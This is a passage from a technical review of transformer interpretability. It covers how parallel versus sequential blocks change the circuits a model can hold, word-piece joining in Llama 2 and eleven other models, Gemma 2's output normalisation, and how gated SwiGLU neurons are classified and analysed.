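A harder test of models trained without windows gave worse results. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) imposed a 256-token window on Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether it could find one fact in a longer text. Each token could also attend to the first four tokens of the text, because pretrained models fail badly without these attention sinks. In one version of the test, accuracy fell from 91.8% on texts of 500 tokens to 34.8% at 1,000 tokens and 14.6% at 4,000.

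Evidence for relay circuits is thin. No published study seems to have identified the heads and intermediate tokens of a relay in Gemma or Mistral on a prompt longer than the window. DeLise and Cromelin say that finding where the information travels would require intervening on the stored keys and values. The obvious first experiment would be to overwrite the keys and values of a few candidate tokens between the code and the question, then check whether the answer changes.

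## How does the layout of a block, parallel or sequential, change the circuits it can hold?

The layout of a block determines whether a layer's MLP can read what the attention heads in the same layer write. It can therefore remove routes between components at the same token, whereas a sliding window removes routes between distant tokens.

In GPT-2, Llama and most other models, the MLP comes after attention. With layer normalisation written out as LN, a sequential block computes

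$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h h(\text{LN}_1(x)), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + m(\text{LN}_2(x^{\text{mid}}))$$

A parallel block gives attention and MLP the same input and adds both outputs at once:

$$x^{\text{next}} = x + \sum_h h(\text{LN}_1(x)) + m(\text{LN}_2(x))$$

*BAM! Just Like That* (2024) instead describes the parallel block as joining the attention and MLP outputs into one long vector and multiplying that vector by a single matrix. This equals the sum above, by the same block-matrix identity that splits an attention layer into heads. So in a parallel block the MLP is formally like one more head, which attends only to its own token and applies a nonlinear function.

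Engineers use the parallel layout for speed. They spread the matrices of a large model over several chips, so each chip computes only part of a component's output, and the chips have to add up their parts before the next component can read the stream. A sequential block needs this exchange twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In a parallel block, each chip first adds its own attention and MLP parts, so one exchange in each direction is enough. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which introduces EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, reports that the layout raised training throughput by 15% in the code used for GPT-J, an earlier 6-billion-parameter model. Loss early in training was similar to that of sequential blocks.

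Google's PaLM and the Pythia models also use the parallel layout. Biderman and colleagues chose it for Pythia partly because it makes training more efficient. They found that it doesn't hurt the performance of the small Pythia models, but they based this on a comparison with Meta's OPT models of the same size. OPT also differs from Pythia in its training data and position encoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layout.

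### Which routes disappear

Here are the two graphs for a two-layer model, where E is the embedding, A1 and A2 are the attention layers, and M1 and M2 are the MLPs. The residual stream also lets every component send its output directly to anything further right.

```
sequential   E ──> A1 ──> M1 ──> A2 ──> M2 ──> logits

                ┌─> A1 ─┐    ┌─> A2 ─┐
parallel     E ─┤       ├────┤       ├──> logits
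                └─> M1 ─┘    └─> M2 ─┘
```

The sequential graph has 15 connections and the parallel graph has 13. The missing two are A1→M1 and A2→M2. They reduce the number of routes from embedding to logits from 16 to 9:

| Components on the route | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| one | 4 | 4 |
| two | 6 | 4 |
| three | 4 | 0 |
| four | 1 | 0 |

A route can cross a sequential layer in four ways (through neither component, through attention, through the MLP, or through both), but a parallel layer only in the first three. This gives $4^L$ routes through $L$ sequential layers and $3^L$ through $L$ parallel ones. If we count each head separately, a parallel model with the dimensions of Pythia-160M (12 layers of 12 heads) has about 1,700 times fewer routes than a sequential model of the same size.

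In a model with $L$ layers, the longest chain of components falls from $2L$ steps with sequential blocks to $L$ with parallel blocks. Llama 2 7B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 layers, but up to 64 components can act one after another in Llama and only 32 in Pythia. A parallel model would need twice as many layers to guarantee the same chains, using only attention or only the MLP in each layer.

The choice of layout does not affect composition between heads. A head in a parallel model can still feed the query, key or value of any head in a later layer, so a previous-token head and an induction head need two layers in either layout. The layout matters for circuits in which attention gathers information and an MLP then processes it, because these fit into one sequential layer but need two parallel ones.

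The last parallel layer is simpler to analyse than its sequential counterpart, because its heads can affect the logits only directly. In a sequential model, the last MLP can still transform what the last layer's heads wrote. Ablation is also slightly easier to interpret in a parallel layer, because removing a head doesn't change the input to that layer's MLP, so the MLP can't compensate.

### A one-layer model with an MLP

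The first MLP of a parallel model reads only the embedding. In a model with rotary positions, the embedding contains nothing about position or context, so the MLP's output depends only on the current token. One can compute it once for every token in the vocabulary and store the results in a table $M_E$. Ignoring normalisation, as before, a one-layer parallel model then expands to

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U(W_E + M_E) + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$$

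A one-layer model with a parallel block has the same path expansion as the 2021 one-layer attention-only model, except for the direct term. The MLP can improve the model's predictions about which token follows the current one, but it can't add any interaction between tokens.

An attention head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay", which is an error. In a one-layer sequential model, the MLP receives the current token "in" together with the information attention has moved from "keep", so it can learn to lower "bay" for that combination. In a one-layer parallel model, the MLP receives only "in", so the error remains unless the two phrases use different heads. In a parallel model with more layers, a later MLP can make the correction.

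A table of the first MLP's output for each token also helps in deeper parallel models. Heads in the second layer read the residual stream after the first MLP has added its output, and the table gives that output exactly. In GPT-2, such a table is only an approximation, because the first MLP also reads the output of the first attention layer.

### One normalisation or two?

Published equations for parallel blocks differ on whether attention and the MLP share one layer normalisation. GPT-J uses one. *GPT-NeoX-20B* reports that its code was meant to do the same but mistakenly applies two independent normalisations. The team noticed this too late to restart training, and later small-scale experiments showed no difference in performance. An earlier draft by Black, Biderman and colleagues describes the parallel layout without mentioning the second normalisation.

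Other implementations follow the code rather than the original intention. EasyDeL, a library that reimplements many models, defines two normalisations in its GPT-NeoX layer. Cerebras, a chip maker, has a GPT-J layer class with an optional extra normalisation for the MLP, which a code comment attributes to NeoX. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with the GPT-NeoX library, so its layers almost certainly have two normalisations as well.

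For circuit analysis, the difference matters less than one might expect. Both normalisations read the same vector $x$, so both subtract the same mean and divide by the same standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}_1(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)} D_1(x - \bar{x}) + b_1, \qquad \text{LN}_2(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)} D_2(x - \bar{x}) + b_2$$

When a parallel layer has separate norms for its heads and its MLP, both norms read the same $x$ and differ only in their learned constants, which can be folded into the weights of the component that reads them. A parallel layer therefore has one input-dependent scalar per token, whether the norm is shared or separate. A sequential layer has two, $1/\sigma(x)$ and $1/\sigma(x^{\text{mid}})$, and the second changes whenever a head in the same layer writes something different. Each component still needs its own constants, so software that folds the attention norm's constants,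 $D_1$, into both the heads and the MLP of a Pythia model would compute the MLP's output incorrectly.

Variable names can be misleading about a block's layout. The second normalisation in EasyDeL's layer is called `post_attention_layernorm`, which describes its place in a sequential block, but in a parallel block it reads the stream before that block's attention has written to it. The class name doesn't determine the layout either, because the layout is a setting. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, GPT-NeoX models use parallel blocks by default, which gives "a slight training speedup at large scales", and users can turn the option off.

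### What a discovery tool has to leave out

Automated circuit discovery searches the graph of components for a small part that reproduces a behaviour. The best-known algorithm, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time. It replaces what one component receives from another with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's output probabilities hardly change.

The graph used for circuit analysis has to match the model's layout. Suppose someone takes a tool built for GPT-2, which includes the connection from attention to the MLP of the same layer, and applies it to Pythia, where the two run in parallel. Such tools typically reconstruct a component's input from the outputs of everything upstream, so this one would add the attention output to the MLP's input, which Pythia never does. The tool would then fail to reproduce the model even with every connection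 intact. If the tool adds only the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, it does reproduce the intact model, but it can give a large score to the connection that doesn't exist.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They wanted to find out whether rare and common tokens use different circuits, and found no reliable evidence that they do. The original ACDC code produced what they call "metric collapse" on these models, and they switched to AutoCircuit, a library by Miller and colleagues that has a setting for parallel blocks, `parallel_attn_mlp`.

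The paper doesn't identify the cause of the collapse. The parallel layout is a plausible cause, since the paper discusses it in the same passage, but numerical precision may be another. The paper reports numerical discrepancies on Pythia with 16-bit arithmetic and uses 32-bit throughout.

One can check their graphs by counting. They treat each head as having one input, without separating query, key and value. In a parallel model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, every head and MLP in layer $l$ (counting from zero) receives the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and the logits receive everything. The number of connections is

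$$(H+1)\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\big(1 + l(H+1)\big) + 1 + L(H+1)$$

For Pythia-70M, with 6 layers of 8 heads, this gives 1,324 connections, the number Bayat Makou and colleagues report. The formula also matches their other four models. Wrongly including connections from attention to the MLP of the same layer would add 48 connections for Pythia-70M. For Pythia-1.4B, it would add 384 to the correct 80,581, an increase of less than 0.5%. A wrong graph is therefore hard to spot from its size, even though each false connection adds many false routes.

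A simple test for any tool and model is to patch the attention output of one layer and record the MLP output of the same layer. In a parallel model, the MLP output must not change, because the MLP doesn't read the attention output of its own layer. Parallel models also have no $x^{\text{mid}}$, so analyses that patch or probe the stream between attention and MLP have no counterpart in them.

### How Llama 2 joins the pieces of a word

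Tokenizers often split a word into pieces, so the model has to work out the word from them. This needs an attention step, because the pieces are at different positions, and probably an MLP step to recognise the combination. That makes it a good case for comparing the two layouts. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces this process in Llama 2 7B, which has sequential blocks.

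One study took English words that the tokenizer represents as one token and fed them to the model in two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". It measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and the residual stream for the unsplit word, both at layer 30 of 32, and called this measure canonicity. Canonicity varies widely between splits. "ad" plus "vanced" gives almost the same next-token predictions as "advanced", but after "advance" plus "d" the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it takes the "d" as the start of a new word. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction matched that for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

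Busigin and Pinter built more than 12,000 pairs of splits, each with one split that works and one that fails. In about half of the pairs, both splits end in the same piece, as in "po·or" (works) and "err·or" (fails). In the others, both begin with the same piece, as in "fo·lder" (works) and "fo·od" (fails). They copied one activation at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far this moved the failed run towards the successful run's word. A score of 0% means no effect, and 100% means that the failed run now represents that word as well as the successful run did.

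| Pair | What differs | Patching attention in layer 1 | Patching the MLP in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| po·or / err·or | first piece | 53% | at most 28% |
| fo·lder / fo·od | last piece | 1% | 53% |

Layer numbering starts at zero, so layer 1 is the second layer. When the two words in a pair differ in their first piece, the MLP at the last position receives the same local token in both runs, so the difference must arrive through attention. When the words share the first piece, attention brings nearly the same vector in both runs (average cosine 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words that begin differently), and patching that vector has almost no effect.

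They conclude that attention carries a signal from the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The evidence for attention is strong. In a control with ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closed only 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words. The 53% for the MLP is harder to interpret. The two runs in those pairs end in different tokens, so the patched MLP output also carries information about the other run's last token, whether or not the MLP has combined it with the first piece. Pairs that share their last token avoid this problem, and in those pairs no single MLP layer closed more than 28% of the gap, with the peak in layer 2. Zeroing the layer 1 MLP at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, but zeroing the layer 0 MLP did comparable damage.

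Three attention heads in layer 1 carry most of the information about the first piece. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects, so the heads work jointly. The effect comes from their value vectors at the first piece, since patching queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. In the terms of the 2021 framework, the heads attend to the preceding piece in both runs, and their OV circuits pass on which piece it was.

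The vectors that these heads write have an average cosine of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the alignment is real but small, and the heads evidently don't write the finished word. The MLP responds to their signal gradually. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal size, canonicity rose from 0.78 to 0.95 with no threshold.

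The patches also changed the model's predictions. After a failed split, the model's top prediction matched its prediction for the unsplit word 3.5% of the time. Patching the attention output raised this to 27.6%, still well below the 60.4% for successful splits.

Words of more than two pieces use relays like those a sliding window would require, even though a single head can reach every piece here. In five-piece words, each middle piece passes on information over two or three layers, starting about one layer later at each successive position. Corrupting all the middle pieces at once lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 21%. Longer words also need more layers. Patching the whole residual stream at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 (the model's third layer) for two-piece words and by layer 6 (the seventh) for six-piece words.

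A linear probe on the stream after layer 2 can also detect whether the joining has worked. A single direction, fitted and tested on isolated words, separated successful from failed splits with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. A second direction, fitted and tested on words in sentences, scored 0.97, and the first still scored 0.91 on words in sentences. All these results concern words that also exist as a single token. Rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits have no unsplit version to compare with, and they may work differently.

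### The same process in twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on eleven more models and found both steps in every one. They sorted the models by position encoding, width, depth, training data, tokenizer and MLP type, but not by block layout, which the table adds. The last two columns give the first layer (counting from zero) after which patching the whole stream at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap.

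| Model | Block | Positions | Two-piece words | Four-piece words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | parallel | rotary | 1 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | parallel | rotary | 3 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | sequential | rotary | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sequential | rotary | 2 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | sequential | ALiBi | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | sequential | learned | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | sequential | learned | 7 | 15 and 17 |
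| OPT 1.3B and 6.7B | sequential | learned | 7 and 10 | 11 and 14 |

Busigin and Pinter describe models with rotary positions as joining words over 1 to 5 layers and models with learned position vectors as taking 5 to 10. BLOOM, which uses ALiBi to lower attention scores in proportion to distance, falls between the two groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative position can pick out the preceding token immediately, while a model with learned positions first has to work out the order of the tokens. They have not tested this explanation, but it fits the way rotary previous-token heads rely on fast-rotating pairs of dimensions.

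Block layout alone can't explain the split between fast and slow models, because Llama 2 and Gemma 2 have sequential blocks and are as fast as the parallel models. But all the slow models are sequential, so this comparison can't show how a parallel model with learned positions would behave.

### Does the MLP step come a layer later in parallel models?

In Llama 2, the attention step and the MLP step that depends on it can both happen in layer 1. In GPT-J and Pythia, an MLP can't use attention's output from its own layer, so the MLP step must come at least one layer after the attention step. The data fit this, but they don't show the delay directly.

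To time the two steps, Busigin and Pinter patched the first piece to find when attention stops reading it, and patched each MLP's output to find where doing so causes the most damage. In every model, the damage peaked during the attention step or just after it. In the rotary models, attention had finished reading by layer 2 or 3, and the MLP damage peaked at layers 2 to 4. These ranges pool the four parallel models with the two sequential ones. They would also look much the same with or without a one-layer delay between attention and the MLP, because the attention step is spread over several layers. An MLP in layer 2 of Pythia can process what attention delivered in layer 1 while the heads in layer 2 are still delivering more.

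The depths in the table don't settle the question either. They come from pairs that differ only in the first piece, so they mainly measure when attention has delivered that piece, which later MLPs can still process after the patch. In Llama 2, patching the attention output of layer 1 closes 53% of the gap and patching the entire stream after layer 1 closes 60.5%, so most of the effect is delivery. GPT-J is the fastest of all the models, reaching 83% after layer 1, which makes it harder to read Pythia's value of 3, against 2 for the sequential rotary models, as the expected delay. GPT-J's heads must therefore deliver most of the first piece in layers 0 and 1. The MLP in layer 1 can use the part that arrived in layer 0, but no MLP can use the rest until layer 2.

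A cleaner experiment would patch one layer's attention output in Pythia or GPT-J while holding the next layer's MLP output at its original value. If most of the effect disappears, the MLP step happens in that next layer, and if most of it remains, the step happens in later layers. The pairs that share their last token can also be used to check the software, because patching the layer 0 MLP at that token must have exactly no effect in a parallel model.

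### Normalising the output as well

Google's Gemma 2 has sequential blocks but normalises each component's output as well as its input. The attention layer first adds up its heads, then rescales the total, and only then adds it to the stream. With $a$ for the sum of the heads' outputs at one token, $G$ for a diagonal matrix of learned gains, and $\rho(a) = \sqrt{\lVert a \rVert^2 / d_{\text{model}}}$,

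$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \frac{1}{\rho(a)}\, G \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h, \qquad a = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

The block keeps all the connections of an ordinary sequential block. Folding $G$ into each head's output matrix lets every head keep a fixed OV circuit. But the heads now share the factor $1/\rho(a)$, which depends on all of them, so changing one head also changes the contributions of all the others in the layer. If this scalar is frozen, the heads' contributions add up again and path expansion works for that input.

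Suppose two heads write vectors of length 5 and 12 at right angles to each other, so their sum has length 13. If normalisation rescales the sum to length 1, the heads contribute 0.38 and 0.92. Removing the second head leaves the first as the whole output, so its contribution grows 2.6-fold, from 0.38 to 1. If both heads support the same answer, the measured loss then understates the second head's effect. The same happens when a backup head takes over, but here no component has to learn to compensate.

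The layer as a whole also loses the ability to write very little, unless it directs its output into dimensions where the gains $G$ are small. In GPT-2, heads with nothing relevant to attend to can produce small outputs that barely change the stream. In Gemma 2, the rescaling enlarges even a small total to standard size, including the remainder when two heads nearly cancel.

Ablating several heads in such a layer needs care. If an experimenter zeroes every head except one to test whether that head is sufficient, normalisation enlarges its output to the size of a whole layer's. Replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages usually keeps the total closer to its normal size, but doesn't match it exactly, since an average over many prompts tends to be shorter than the individual vectors.

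Patching the output of an entire attention layer avoids the problem. The rescaling depends only on that output, so patching before or after it gives the same result. Busigin and Pinter's layer-level results for Gemma 2 are therefore as easy to interpret as those for Llama 2, but anyone searching for individual heads in Gemma 2, as they did in Llama 2, would have to specify whether the scalar is frozen.

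The same choice arises in discovery tools that work on single connections. When a tool corrupts the connection from one head to one later component, that component should receive a changed attention output while all others receive the original. The real model has only one scale per token in each layer, so the tool must either freeze it or compute a separate one for each receiving component, and the two options can give the same connection different scores. MLPs in Gemma 2 have their own output normalisation, which couples the neurons of a layer in the same way.

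## What does a neuron compute in a gated MLP?

Block layout determines what an MLP can read, and the MLP's activation function determines what each neuron can do with it. A GPT-2 neuron reads the stream vector $x$ through an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and writes along an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, with GELU as the nonlinear function in between. GELU is a smooth function that barely changes large positive numbers and sends large negative ones close to zero. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the layer computes

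$$m(x) = \sum_n \text{GELU}(w_{\text{in}}^n \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}^n$$

A GPT-2 neuron adds 1.95 times its output vector when the dot product is 2, and subtracts 0.05 times that vector when the dot product is −2. GELU never falls below −0.17, so to a first approximation the neuron either adds a positive multiple of its output vector or does nothing.

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed treating an MLP layer as a key-value memory. Each neuron's input vector is a key that matches certain contexts, and its output vector is the value that the layer adds when the key matches. Multiplying a value by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses this method to identify prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower them, from their output vectors alone.

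### Two readings and one output

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use SwiGLU neurons, which have three weight vectors. The gate vector $w_{\text{gate}}$ and the input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ each read from the stream, and the neuron multiplies the two results:

$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x, \qquad a = \text{Swish}(g)\, u, \qquad \text{output} = a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

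Here $\text{Swish}(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$, which has much the same shape as GELU. Gemma's GeGLU neurons use GELU instead. Without the nonlinearity, the neuron would be a product of two linear readings, as in a bilinear MLP. The matrix names in model code can be misleading. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* that the "up" matrix comes just before the nonlinearity in GPT-2-style models, but in gated models the "gate" matrix does, and the "up" matrix gives the purely linear reading.

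A gated neuron splits into two parts, much as an attention head does. If one freezes every gate at its recorded value, the layer becomes a linear map, $\sum_n \text{Swish}(g_n)\, w_{\text{out}}^n (w_{\text{in}}^n)^T$. The input and output vectors determine what the neuron moves, like an OV circuit, and the gate determines how much, like an attention weight. Unlike an attention weight, a gate can be slightly negative.

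Take a neuron with $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{out}} = (0, 1)$. Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream represents how strongly the model predicts that a verb comes next, and the second how strongly it predicts the token "review".

| Gate reading $g$ | Input reading $u$ | $\text{Swish}(g)$ | Activation $a$ | Effect on "review" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | +5.72 | favoured, and now more so |
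| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | disfavoured, and now more so |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | favoured, and now slightly less |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | +0.54 | disfavoured, and now slightly less |
| −6 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.03 | almost none |

With the gate open, the neuron can add or subtract its output vector with equal strength, which a GPT-2 neuron can't do. With the gate slightly below zero, the neuron does the reverse of what it does when open, because Swish dips below zero there, reaching its lowest value, −0.28, at about $g = -1.28$. The dip is small, but it multiplies the input reading, so if $u$ were 20 in the third row, the activation would be −5.4, about as strong as with an open gate.

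Flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses the sign of every activation in the table but leaves the neuron's output unchanged. More generally, multiplying $w_{\text{in}}$ by any nonzero number and dividing $w_{\text{out}}$ by the same number leaves the output unchanged. So the sign and size of a gated neuron's activation are meaningful only through the product $a\,w_{\text{out}}$. GPT-2's neurons can't be rescaled this way because GELU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

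### What "the text that activates this neuron" leaves out

A common way to describe a neuron is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the tokens with the highest activations, and look for what they have in common. In a gated model, these tokens show only the contexts in which the neuron adds its output vector. The contexts in which it subtracts that vector have the most negative activations. Which contexts rank highest depends on the arbitrary sign of the weights learned in training. Ranking by absolute value doesn't help because it mixes the two kinds of context.

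Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in OLMo-7B, an open model with SwiGLU, that promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. Over 20 million tokens, the activation ranged from −6.14 to 2.67. Someone who looked only at the highest activations would take it for a suppression neuron. Methods that use only output vectors have the same ambiguity about sign. To adapt the prediction and suppression labels to OLMo, Gerstner and Schütze had to guess each neuron's usual activation sign from the cosine between its gate and input vectors, which they call not very trustworthy.

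A gated layer can still be written in key-value form. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, write it as $\sum_n k_n v_n$, where the value $v_n$ is the output vector and the key activation $k_n$ is the product $a$. But the key is no longer a single pattern to match, and the layer can subtract a value as well as add it.

Liu and colleagues gave four gated models multiple-choice questions and used each neuron as a predictor that picks the answer with the highest activation. Most neurons scored near chance, and a small group scored well above it. Others scored well below chance but did well when used to pick the answer with the lowest activation. These two groups need not be different kinds of neuron, since flipping the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ turns a neuron from one group into a neuron from the other. When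 Liu and colleagues projected the values of the best predictors onto the vocabulary, the top tokens had no apparent connection with truth. They suggest gating as one possible reason, but also note that about half of GPT-2's values match no identifiable concept.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weight vector into directions that each affect a small set of tokens, then described each direction separately. When combined, these descriptions won two to three times as many head-to-head comparisons as descriptions based on top-activating text. To study what a neuron reads, the researchers used only the gate vector, because gate values are mostly positive and therefore simpler to analyse. This leaves out the input vector, which determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector when the gate is open.

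### How circuit studies count a gated neuron

Recent circuit studies usually define a gated neuron's activation as the product $a$, the number that enters the final matrix of the MLP. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) freezes and zeroes neurons at this point, and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same activation for models whose MLPs, unlike GPT-2's, are not plain. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), which traces circuits of attention heads and single neurons in three models that process images and text, describes the $n$-th neuron as the $n$-th row of the first MLP matrix combined with the $n$-th column of the second. That description comes from work on ungated models, and in a gated MLP it has to include a row from each of the two reading matrices.

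The product works well as a unit for building circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that match verbs to subjects, as in "The parents are". Circuits built from these products were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the behaviour when they replaced the activations of all the remaining neurons with their averages. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neuron circuits are smaller because the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons meaningful in a way that the coordinates of the residual stream are not.

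Tracing a circuit further back requires dividing the credit for $a$ between the components that influenced $g$ and those that influenced $u$. Arora and colleagues treat the gate's curvature as fixed and apply the "half rule", which halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply. For the neuron in the first row of the table, the gate side and the input side each get 2.86, which adds up to the activation of 5.72. Without the halving, each side would get 5.72, and the total would be twice the activation. The equal split is a convention that makes the attributions add up. It doesn't measure which reading matters more, since setting either one to zero removes the whole 5.72.

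Patching the product also hides which reading changed. Suppose a clean run has $g = 3$ and $u = 2$. If a corrupted run has $g = 3$ and $u = -2$, the sign of the neuron's output has flipped, while if it has $g = -6$ and $u = 2$, the neuron has switched off. Patching $g$ and $u$ separately distinguishes the two cases and takes only one extra experiment per neuron.

### Six classes from three cosines

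Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by how their output vector relates to the directions they read. They compute the cosines between the three weight vectors, which takes less than a minute per model and requires no text. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. The sign of $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ determines whether an open neuron strengthens or weakens the direction it reads through $w_{\text{in}}$, so this cosine is classed as positive, near zero or negative. The sign of $\cos(w_{\text{gate}}, w_{\text{out}})$ has no meaning on its own, because flipping $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ together reverses it without changing the neuron's output, so this cosine is classed only as near zero or not.

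| Class | $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ | Size of $\cos(w_{\text{gate}}, w_{\text{out}})$ | Share of neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | in between | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
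| Orthogonal output | in between | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

An enrichment neuron writes more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron removes what it detects. In the conditional versions, the gate responds to something else, such as whether a verb is likely in the "review" example. A proportional change neuron writes along the direction its gate detects, and the input reading sets the amount and sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unlike either of the directions it reads.

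A neuron may not fit the pure form of its class because of how its gate and input vectors are related. For example, if the two vectors are at right angles and the output vector lies halfway between them, its cosine with each is 0.71, and Gerstner and Schütze call the neuron "atypical enrichment". The shares above include such neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze applied the method to twelve models from the Gemma 2, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi families. In all of them, the median of $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, which is typical, about 25% of neurons belong to one of the first five classes, rising to 50% in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In the late layers, the few neurons outside the orthogonal class are mostly proportional change or depletion neurons.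 They suggest that the early-middle layers enrich the stream with related concepts, such as adding "Dublin" when "Ireland" is present, and that the last layers remove information that isn't needed for the next prediction.

The class names can make the pattern sound sharper than it is. Plain enrichment and plain depletion are very rare in OLMo-7B, so "enrichment in the early-middle layers" means conditional enrichment, and "depletion late" describes a shift in the median and a small cluster of neurons. The cutoff cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, is far from chance in a stream with thousands of dimensions, but it doesn't divide the neurons into separate groups. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters that straddle the cutoff, and almost no neurons have cosines near 1 or −1.

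### Six neurons and double checking

Gerstner and Schütze examined one OLMo-7B neuron from each of the six classes. They chose neurons from the last layers with strong effects on particular tokens, and they acknowledge that this makes the examples clearer than average.

| Class | Token | Highest activation | Lowest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | "review" | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| Conditional enrichment | "well" | 18.63 | −3.66 |
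| Depletion | "again" | 5.12 | −3.48 |
| Conditional depletion | "these" | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| Proportional change | "when" | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| Orthogonal output | "there" | 14.41 | −2.31 |

A small change in the threshold can change a neuron's class. The conditional depletion neuron's gate and output vectors have a cosine of −0.4992, so with a threshold of 0.499 it would have been classified as a plain depletion neuron.

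In the depletion neuron, the input vector points towards "again", while the gate and output vectors point away from it. The strongest positive activations often come just before "meanwhile" or "instead", where the neuron lowers the logit of the similar word "again". After a word such as "once", the residual stream points weakly towards "again", so its dot product with the input vector is positive and its dot product with the gate vector is slightly negative. This makes the activation negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector, which makes "again" more likely. In these contexts the neuron reinforces the direction it reads, even though its weights classify it as a depletion neuron.

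In most neurons, the gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular, but they often detect the same concept, a pattern that Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $(1, 1)$. A neuron with $(1, 0)$ as both its gate and input vectors would have strong positive activations on half of the plane. With $(1, 0)$ as the gate vector and $(0, 1)$ as the input vector, it has them on only a quarter, so it detects $(1, 1)$ more precisely.

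The precision has a drawback that their account doesn't mention. When the gate reading is positive and the input reading is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector. A double-checking neuron therefore works well only if such inputs are rare or the subtraction is useful.

### Do running models bear the classes out?

Cosines between weights describe what a neuron would do in each sign case, but not how often each case occurs. Cosines also don't translate directly into meaning. Double checking shows that nearly perpendicular vectors can represent the same concept, and vectors with a cosine of 0.7 can represent different ones. Gerstner and Schütze left ablations to later work.

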